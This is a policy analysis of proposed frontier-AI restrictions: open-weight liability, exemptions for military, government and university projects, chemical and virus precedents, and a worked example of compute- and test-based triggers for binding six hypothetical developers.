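Proposals to limit open-weight models caused a public fight in July 2026. Masnick writes in *ai safety*, a series of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that the Trump administration was considering a ban or limits. Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick accused it of wanting to ban everything that made the models good.

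The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would have government evaluators test models before deployment, require the models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe these provisions but don't mention a ban on open weights. The argument that the draft would end open publishing depends on how the testing and liability rules would apply to a model its developer no longer controls.

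A closed model might pass the government's tests because its safeguards block dangerous requests. For an open model, evaluators would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. The same model could then be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. Testing open models this way would stop companies from publishing models with a specified dangerous capability, which is reasonable because nobody can reverse publication. Companies could still publish models well below the threshold.

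If liability extended to whatever strangers did with modified copies, the draft could even end open publishing by American frontier companies without forbidding it. Suppose a company expects to earn $20 million from services built around an open model, and the model has a one in 200 chance of doing $10 billion of damage to others. The company's expected liability is $50 million, so it won't publish. A closed developer facing the same claims could reduce the risk by monitoring its users and fixing problems as they appear.

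Supporters of the liability rule can answer that this effect is intended. If a model's expected damage exceeds what it earns, the developer should bear that cost instead of the victims. But comparing damage with earnings leaves out benefits that the developer of an open model can't charge for, such as free use by researchers and small firms. The rule would also do little about models that companies publish from China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbor for open-weight models, which would legally protect developers that meet certain conditions.

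A compromise would make the original developer responsible for what the model could do when it was published, including anything a worst-case study should have revealed. A firm that later gave the model a new dangerous ability would be responsible for that ability.

The sponsors may still change the draft. When they published its outline in November, Representative Beyer said they were seeking comments from experts, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs described the proposal as a floor that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, so even with a federal safe harbor, a state could impose the liability that Congress had left out. Because people can download published weights anywhere, the strictest large state could in effect decide whether an American company publishes its weights.

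## Exemptions for government, military and academic projects

A restriction can also exempt some developers. A military laboratory may want a dangerous capability in order to defend against it, a university may be studying how to control it, and government testers have to run dangerous models to find out what the models can do. An exemption lets this work continue, but it means someone is still using or improving a dangerous model.

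### What present law exempts

The European Union has the broadest written exemptions. The AI Act, reproduced in part in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor gets the same treatment as an army. But according to the Act's introductory text, if someone later uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user must make sure the system complies.

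The military exclusion refers to AI *systems*, while the Act's duties for the most advanced AI apply to *models*. A model that a company trained only for a defense ministry would probably still escape those duties, because the same article preserves member states' authority over national security. But the limits of that authority are unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the exception is in tension with EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security. For example, an intelligence agency and the police could both use a model that finds software flaws, but only the intelligence agency's work is normally excluded.

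Two more exclusions protect research. One covers models that developers build and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, development and prototyping before a system or model goes on the market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. The pre-market exclusion would be risky in a trigger-based law, because a company could describe its most dangerous unreleased model as a research project while it used the model only internally. Under the Act's introductory text, however, the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk.

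The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing center, without limiting that exemption to research. The act doesn't cover government developers, because the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) applies to a "person" and defines the word to include only nongovernmental bodies.

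The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has "no broad explicit university exemption", according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports the same. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

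The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses New York's definition of a person but not its university exemption. The University of Illinois, a public body, could therefore probably train a model above 10^26 operations without coming under the law, while Northwestern, a private university, could not. Northwestern would count as a *large* developer because its yearly revenue from all sources is well above $500 million.

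All three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The July FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion and no exemption for universities or the military. The exclusion would matter more in the federal bill because the risk from the Pentagon's own lawful use of a model couldn't justify an emergency order. The bill doesn't make clear whether a contractor's work for the Pentagon is the government's activity or the contractor's.

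### Organization, model or project

Legislators have to decide whether an exemption covers an organization, a model or a project. An organization exemption covers everything that body does, which is how New York treats Empire AI. A model exemption covers one set of weights wherever it goes. A project exemption covers a described piece of work, such as training one model at one site for one customer, but not other uses of the result. New York's "to the extent" wording for universities comes close to a project exemption.

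Suppose a commercial developer signs a contract with the Defense Department to train a model that finds flaws in military software. The training takes 5×10^26 operations and costs about $700 million at the chip prices used earlier. The model is above the danger threshold for hacking, and another company's model has already triggered a 90-day ban on training, using or selling models with that ability. The developer wants to deliver a copy to the department and then use the same weights in a security product for banks.

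| What the exemption covers | Training under the contract | The department's own use | Sale to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies only | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Government bodies and their contractors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The project | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

An exemption for government bodies alone would give the military little, since it mostly relies on companies for advanced models. Its dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about the terms for using a commercial model. Extending the exemption to contractors would be too broad, because a company could free all its models from the ban by signing a $200,000 contract with any agency. Exempting only the model supplied under the contract would limit the exemption to one set of weights, but banks and everyone else could then buy the capability that the ban was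 meant to hold back.

The project exemption gives the most sensible result, although it still helps the contractor. The contractor's researchers keep working while its rivals' researchers wait, and the contractor could use the military model's outputs to train a commercial one. The exemption should therefore forbid using the model's weights or outputs outside the project.

Existing texts would handle the contractor in different ways:

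- Under the EU AI Act, the sale to banks would bring the product under the law, but a defense ministry could go on using its own copy outside it.
- The state laws would treat the contractor as an ordinary private developer. Delivering the model to the department would probably count as deployment and require a public report, with redactions for national security. In California, a secrecy clause in the contract might override even that, so the company and the Pentagon could in effect write their own exemption.
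- The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the contractor delay its public report until the first ordinary deployment, provided that it sent the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time it delivered the model.
- An expired bill, the US Congress's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have counted the delivery as deployment. The government could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and blocked the delivery if it found the risks too high.

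The July bill could also have the effect of a project exemption without including one. An emergency order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" or to particular purposes, so the Secretary could ban the sale to banks without restricting the department's use. The disadvantage is that the outcome would depend on how the Secretary wrote each order.

### The arguments for and against exemptions

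A ban with no exemptions would prevent CAISI and its British counterpart from running the capability tests described earlier, even though they have to decide when to lift the ban. Researchers who work on safeguards also need a model with the dangerous capability, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one.

The argument for exempting the military is that foreign developers won't obey an American restriction. If one of them is ten months behind, the Pentagon has ten months to learn what the capability makes possible and to repair its own software, and a ban on military use would waste that time.

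The argument against exemptions is that the danger doesn't depend on who trains the model. The US National Security Agency developed a hacking tool called EternalBlue for its own use. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it, and a month later attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A thief who copied the weights of a military model could also publish them or use them in attacks, and the model would be far more versatile than EternalBlue.

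Rivals will also suspect that an exemption is a way around the rules. Competitors can't see what a contractor does under a secret contract, and foreign governments would see American companies stop work while military projects continued in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a bad precedent. It allows work on disease agents for protective purposes but sets no numerical limits and provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat.

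The arguments for exemptions mostly justify using an existing model under strict controls. Testers, safety researchers and people defending military networks can do much of their work on the model that triggered the restriction. They may not need a stronger model, so their case for an exemption to train one is much weaker.

### Two precedents: nerve agents and viruses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an exemption with numbers in it. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but it lets each member state keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, for research, medicine and protection against attack. Its main limits are:

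- A state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for all permitted purposes.
- It may run one small production facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 liters.
- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.
- Other approved facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine.
- A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine has no duty to declare it.

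States must declare the larger facilities in advance and report on them every year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them. The 100-gram allowance doesn't cover protective work, so a small defense laboratory faces closer scrutiny under the treaty than a small medical one. Current AI laws, by contrast, tend to give defense work more freedom than civilian work.

Declarations help only if they are complete. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove or destroy. Inspectors later found gaps in its declaration, and investigators concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

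The virus precedent restricted funding instead of quantities. In October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread through the air between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

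After reviews, NIH let 10 of the 21 projects continue. The other 11, eight on influenza and three on MERS, stayed ineligible for federal money until the pause ended in December 2017, more than three years after it began. Some of the 10 had good grounds for an exemption, such as work on laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments. But NIH was reviewing projects it had chosen to fund. An AI exemption would look more credible if the agency paying for a project had no say in approving it.

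The pause also didn't bind researchers who used private money. The White House could only ask them to stop voluntarily. This gap was fairly small in virus research, because so much of the work depends on federal grants. The same gap in an AI rule would leave out nearly all frontier training, since private investors pay for it. In May 2025 a presidential order on the same kind of virus research directed officials to draw up a plan for work without federal funding as well.

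### Could a university train a frontier model?

At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The National Science Foundation has put its spending on AI research at a little over $700 million a year nationwide, so one such run would use a fifth of that budget. A run of 10^27 operations, about the size of today's leading models, would cost twice the whole budget. Time is as large an obstacle as money. A cluster of 1,000 chips, large by academic standards, would need almost eight years to finish a run of 10^26 operations.

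Exempting universities from a training threshold of 10^26 operations currently affects almost nobody. Empire AI is a possible exception. New York and its partners announced more than $400 million for it in 2024, enough to rent the computing power for two training runs of that size, and its exemption is the only one that the state didn't limit to academic research.

The exemption matters more when a company pays for the computing. Suppose a company gives a New York university $420 million worth of computing, and professors use it to train a model with 3×10^26 operations. They publish several papers on the model and give the company the weights. The university is exempt because it was doing academic research. The RAISE Act counts a company as a developer only if it has trained a frontier model, and this company can argue that it never has.

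New York's original act would have treated a company that acquired all the rights to a model as its developer. The final text has no such clause, although the National Law Review still described the university exemption as conditional in January 2026. A regulator could argue that the company and the university were a "group of persons acting in concert", which the final act treats as one person. Ending the exemption whenever the weights leave the university would be simpler.

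Academic work would also matter much more after a biological trigger. The nonprofit Arc Institute developed the DNA model Evo 2 with university researchers and Nvidia, and training it would cost less than $3 million at these prices. If a restriction set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, as President Biden's executive order did for reporting, a training run of that size would cost about $140,000, which one laboratory's grant could cover. Universities and research institutes would then be among the main developers near the threshold, and a blanket academic exemption would defeat much of the restriction's purpose.

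If the restriction depended on test results instead of compute, it could also cover a university that only fine-tuned an open-weight model, and the project could then go ahead only with an exemption.

### Narrower exemptions

A trigger-based law could borrow the chemical treaty's combination of size limits, declarations and inspections. In the five-developer example, the triggering run used 3×10^27 operations. Developers that the restriction binds could still train models for approved research within limits like these:

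| Exempt work | Largest run | Cost at earlier prices | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety project | 3×10^25 | $42 million | Notice only |
| Declared project | 3×10^26 | $420 million | Approval, secure site and inspection |
| One government site | 3×10^27 | $4.2 billion | The same, plus notice to Congress |

The fractions are only illustrative, but the top limit is meant to ensure that no exempt run is larger than the one that revealed the danger. That would make it harder to advance the frontier under cover of the exemption. The limits should include the compute used to train any model the project starts from. Otherwise a small project could take the triggering model and make it more dangerous with a few days of fine-tuning.

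Size limits would still work less well for AI than for chemicals. A tonne of nerve agent can't be copied, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and each copy is as capable as the original. Exemptions would therefore have to rely more on security. An exempt project could keep its weights on computers with no outside connection, require two people to approve any access, and employ only vetted staff. Given AI Futures Project's doubts about company security, an ordinary commercial data center probably shouldn't qualify.

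Each project would also need a written declaration of its purpose, sponsor, site, maximum computing and end date. Military projects could make theirs in secret. The July FRONTIER Act would require every emergency order to be sent to certain committees of Congress within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. Exemptions could be sent to the same committees in the same way. Each exemption should lapse after a fixed period unless someone outside the sponsoring agency renews it.

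Inspectors could do part of their job without learning what a military model can do. They could use chip records, electricity use and access logs to check how much computing a project had used and whether copies of the model had left the site. CAISI staff with security clearances could inspect American projects. Persuading a foreign government that a project complies is harder. A chemical inspector can see whether a reaction vessel holds 100 liters or 10,000, but a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Foreign inspectors would need access to the computing records, and no military has agreed to that.

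## One trigger and six developers: comparing the tests

In this worked example, six American developers are at different distances from a danger threshold for hacking ability. The leader's model has crossed the threshold, and a regulator imposes a 180-day restriction. The developers it binds must stop any work that would bring a model closer to that level of hacking ability. All the figures are invented.

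| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | AI revenue a year | AI spending a year | Hacking test score | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3×10^27 | $60 billion | $45 billion | 62% | Already there |
| Near rival | 1.5×10^27 | $30 billion | $25 billion | 58% | 3 months |
| Efficient developer | 8×10^25 | $150 million | $400 million | 55% | 4 months |
| Private laboratory | 10^27 | None | $2 billion | 49% | 5 months |
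| National laboratory | 2×10^26 | None | $500 million | 32% | 12 months |
| Open-weight publisher | 1.5×10^26 | $700 million | $600 million | 30% | 13 months |

The leader's budget is realistic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The catch-up times come from the formula for fast followers, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same growth rate for compute and a range of twofold to sixfold a year for efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the falling price of running benchmarks that efficiency improves about threefold a year.

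On compute alone, the efficient developer would be 16 months behind. In this hypothetical case, better methods and data let it get 15 times as much out of each operation, which cuts the gap to four months. That advantage is large but possible. DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early distilled model, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

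A foreign developer outside the regulator's reach is ten months behind, so no test can gain more than ten months.

### Whom each test binds

In the next table, the delay gained is the shortest catch-up time among the developers a test does not bind. A developer is bound without need if it would have taken more than 180 days to reach the threshold. A designation that begins after the trigger takes 105 days, as MetLife's did.

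| Test | Bound besides the leader | First free developer to catch up | Delay gained | Bound without need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^25 | All five | Foreign developer | 10 months | 2 |
| Fixed line at 10^26 | All except the efficient developer | Efficient developer | 4 months | 2 |
| One tenth of the triggering run | Rival, private laboratory | Efficient developer | 4 months | 0 |
| Over 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Rival, publisher | Efficient developer | 4 months | 1 |
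| Over 10^26 and $1 billion in yearly spending | Rival, private laboratory | Efficient developer | 4 months | 0 |
| Capability equivalence, tested once | Rival, efficient developer | Private laboratory | 5 months | 0 |
| Designation begun after the trigger | Nobody for 105 days | Rival | 3 months | 0 |
| Designation from a list prepared earlier | Rival, efficient developer, private laboratory | Foreign developer | 10 months | 0 |

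Restricting only the leader would gain three months, because the rival would then catch up. Four of the tests gain just one month more, because they all miss the efficient developer, which would catch up in four months. Some of the restrictions they do impose therefore gain nothing, such as stopping the private laboratory, which is five months behind.

Lowering the compute line doesn't help if the law keeps a size condition. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines a 10^25 line with revenue and spending conditions. This formula would bind the rival, the private laboratory and the publisher, but not the efficient developer, and would gain the same four months.

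A 10^25 line without a size condition does very well on delay in this case, but a case with six developers leaves out most of the harmless developers it would bind. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above even 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Historically, the median year has had only three notable models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A band tied to the triggering run would therefore bind far fewer harmless developers than a fixed line would.

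With a margin of 10 points, the equivalence test covers the efficient developer, which is 7 points behind the leader. But a single test exempts the private laboratory, which is 13 points behind, even though it will reach the threshold before the restriction ends.

Designation from a prepared list looks perfect only because the case assumes the regulator judged every developer correctly. If officials had put the efficient developer at 16 months, as its compute suggests, they would have left it off the list and gained four months.

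Exempting the national laboratory as a government project would not change any of these delays, because the laboratory is a year behind. If it were two months behind, the exemption would cut every delay in the table to two months.

### A combined procedure

A better procedure would use numbers to decide which developers to restrict on the first day, then correct those numbers with tests. Every developer above 10^25 FLOP would already be reporting its training runs and giving government testers access to its best model.

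| Day | Step | Developers bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold every developer whose largest run is at least a tenth of the triggering run | Leader, rival, private laboratory |
| 10 | Give the other reporting developers a 200-task test, and designate any not shown to be weaker | The same three, plus the efficient developer |
| 40 | Finish a 2,000-task test of the held developers, and release any that the regulator can't show to be equivalent | Leader, rival, efficient developer |
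| 70, 100 and 130 | Retest the released developers | The private laboratory rejoins on day 130 |
| 180 | End the restriction | None |

The burden of proof changes on day 40. Until then, a developer stays bound unless the test shows that it is more than 10 points behind the leader. The national laboratory and the publisher easily meet this standard on the 200-task test, because their scores are at least 30 points below the leader's and the margin of error is about 8. The efficient developer stays bound, because its true gap could be from 0 to 15 points.

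From day 40, the regulator has to prove equivalence. With 2,000 tasks, the 90% interval for the private laboratory's gap is about 10.4 to 15.6 points, so the regulator releases the laboratory. The intervals for the rival and the efficient developer lie below 10 points, so both stay bound. A developer that refused access would keep the burden of proof and stay bound.

The private laboratory can then resume work, but it must take a test every month. If its score rises steadily towards 62%, it will be about 5 points behind the leader at the third retest and will rejoin the group.

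Whether that last step is necessary depends on what the hold stopped. If the laboratory made no progress for 40 days, it would reach the threshold on about day 188, after the restriction had ended. But a hold that stops only large training runs may delay the laboratory very little. Lifland (2026) modeled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while research continued, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. With so short a delay, the laboratory would reach the threshold on about day 150, although the retest on day 70 would probably catch it. The hold should therefore cover research aimed at the dangerous ability as well as training.

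#### What the law would need

The July FRONTIER Act already contains much of this timetable. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer any application to lift an order. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the danger, a final order would have to include a technical assessment using them.

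Each of the bill's orders would cover only one developer, and none could apply to the efficient developer, which is below the compute threshold. Courts also generally could not review a provisional order until there was a final one. For the first 40 days, a company held by mistake would have to rely on the department's own hearing, so the hold has to be short.

Congress could write the band and the deadlines into the statute and let the agency define the tests. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this as a common arrangement, in which the statutory definition has the authority of Congress and the agency keeps a more detailed one up to date. Designation by test result also has a voluntary precedent. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes a June 2 executive order that asks companies to submit models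 30 days before a full public release. Officials assess each model's hacking ability to determine when it should be designated a "covered" frontier model.

The fixed end date follows the advice in Third Way's *Check Before Launch* that decisions to block a model be time-limited and reversible. A much longer restriction would also require different tools. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research, because new methods would keep lowering the compute needed to build a dangerous model.

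The leader will want the order lifted before day 180, but deleting the model isn't a reliable way to achieve that, because training leaves many copies of a model's weights on many chips, and *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The regulator could instead lift the order once the leader had tested safeguards and accepted monitoring of how it runs the model.

#### The errors that remain

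The procedure gains the full 180 days and does not bind the national laboratory or the publisher. It avoids the main error of the compute and size tests by finding the efficient developer within 10 days, and it avoids the main error of a single equivalence test by repeating the test.

The day-40 test can still give the wrong result by chance. If the efficient developer's true gap is exactly 7 points, a 2,000-task test has about a 61% chance of proving equivalence, so the regulator would release the developer by mistake nearly four times in ten. A retest a month later, with the gap down to about 5 points, would prove equivalence more than 90% of the time, so the error would usually give the developer one month of unrestricted work.

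A developer that deliberately scored low would escape in the same way, and for longer. A developer that trained below 10^25 FLOP by copying a stronger model would also escape, because it would never have reported to anyone.

Another weakness is that the procedure treats the publisher as 13 months behind, even though outsiders can improve the earlier models whose weights they have already downloaded. Published techniques often achieve improvements equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, which would cut the gap to about six months. The regulator should test the publisher's model with the best available tools attached, and warn software makers if the score rises quickly.

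Some companies might also violate the order. The July bill sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That maximum is about 6% of the leader's daily revenue but 24 days of revenue for the efficient developer. The criminal penalties for willful violations would matter more to the leader than the civil penalty.

#### What it costs

The largest cost comes before any trigger. On the earlier estimate, writing 2,000 hacking tasks takes 20 people about a year. Adding similar sets for biology and automated AI research would bring the total to 60 people. With four testers for each of the six developers, the regulator needs about 84 specialists, or $21 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each. These rough figures leave out lawyers, computing and the work of keeping the tasks secret and up to date.

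The regulator's testing staff costs little compared with a slow decision. The private laboratory spends about $5.5 million a day, so four idle days could cost it more than the regulator spends on that staff in a year. The 40-day hold could waste up to $219 million of the laboratory's spending, although it would keep its staff and could use its chips for other work.

Access may be harder to obtain than money. Testers need security clearances and, by the first day, a secure connection to six developers' unreleased models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could start testing immediately, but a regulator would need the same arrangement at every reporting developer, including small ones. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint describes federal preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions that the rest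 depends on. Without those methods and institutions, the 10-day and 40-day deadlines would be unrealistic.

### If efficiency improves faster

The case assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year, but the true rate is very uncertain. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho and colleagues looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and also found a median of about tenfold. However, their individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and they call the method quite unreliable. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each estimate is based on few models.

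The highest estimate used here comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper looks at the least compute any model has needed to match an existing level of ability. That is close to what a follower does, but the estimate depends partly on subjective weights.

The table recalculates the catch-up times in months, keeping everything else the same.

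| Developer | Efficiency ×2 a year | ×3 (original) | ×10 | ×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near rival | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Efficient developer | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Private laboratory | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Foreign developer | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| National laboratory | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Open-weight publisher | 15.6 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

At a rate of ten times a year, a 180-day restriction still needs to bind the same three followers, and the combined procedure still gains all 180 days. The four tests that miss the efficient developer gain less than three months instead of four.

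The results for a 90-day restriction do change with the rate. At the original rate, the rival needs 93 days, so restricting the leader alone would be just enough. At ten times a year, the rival needs 65 days and the efficient developer 86. The regulator would then have to bind both as well as the leader, and a compute or size test that missed the efficient developer would no longer protect the full 90 days. A regulator that trusted the slower estimate could wrongly conclude that it didn't need to look for small, efficient companies.

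At 60 times a year, no domestic rule can gain 180 days, because the foreign developer reaches the threshold on about day 144. The restriction should end then or come up for review. The national laboratory would now reach the threshold within 180 days, but binding it would still gain nothing because the foreign developer would get there first. Monthly retests would be too infrequent, since they might catch the private laboratory only ten days before it crossed the threshold.

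The width of the band depends on the same assumption. To cover every developer of ordinary efficiency that could catch up within 180 days, the cutoff has to be about a quarter of the triggering run if the assumed rate is three times a year, a seventh if it is ten times and a seventeenth if it is 60 times. A cutoff of one tenth makes the band wide enough for the first two rates but not for the third.
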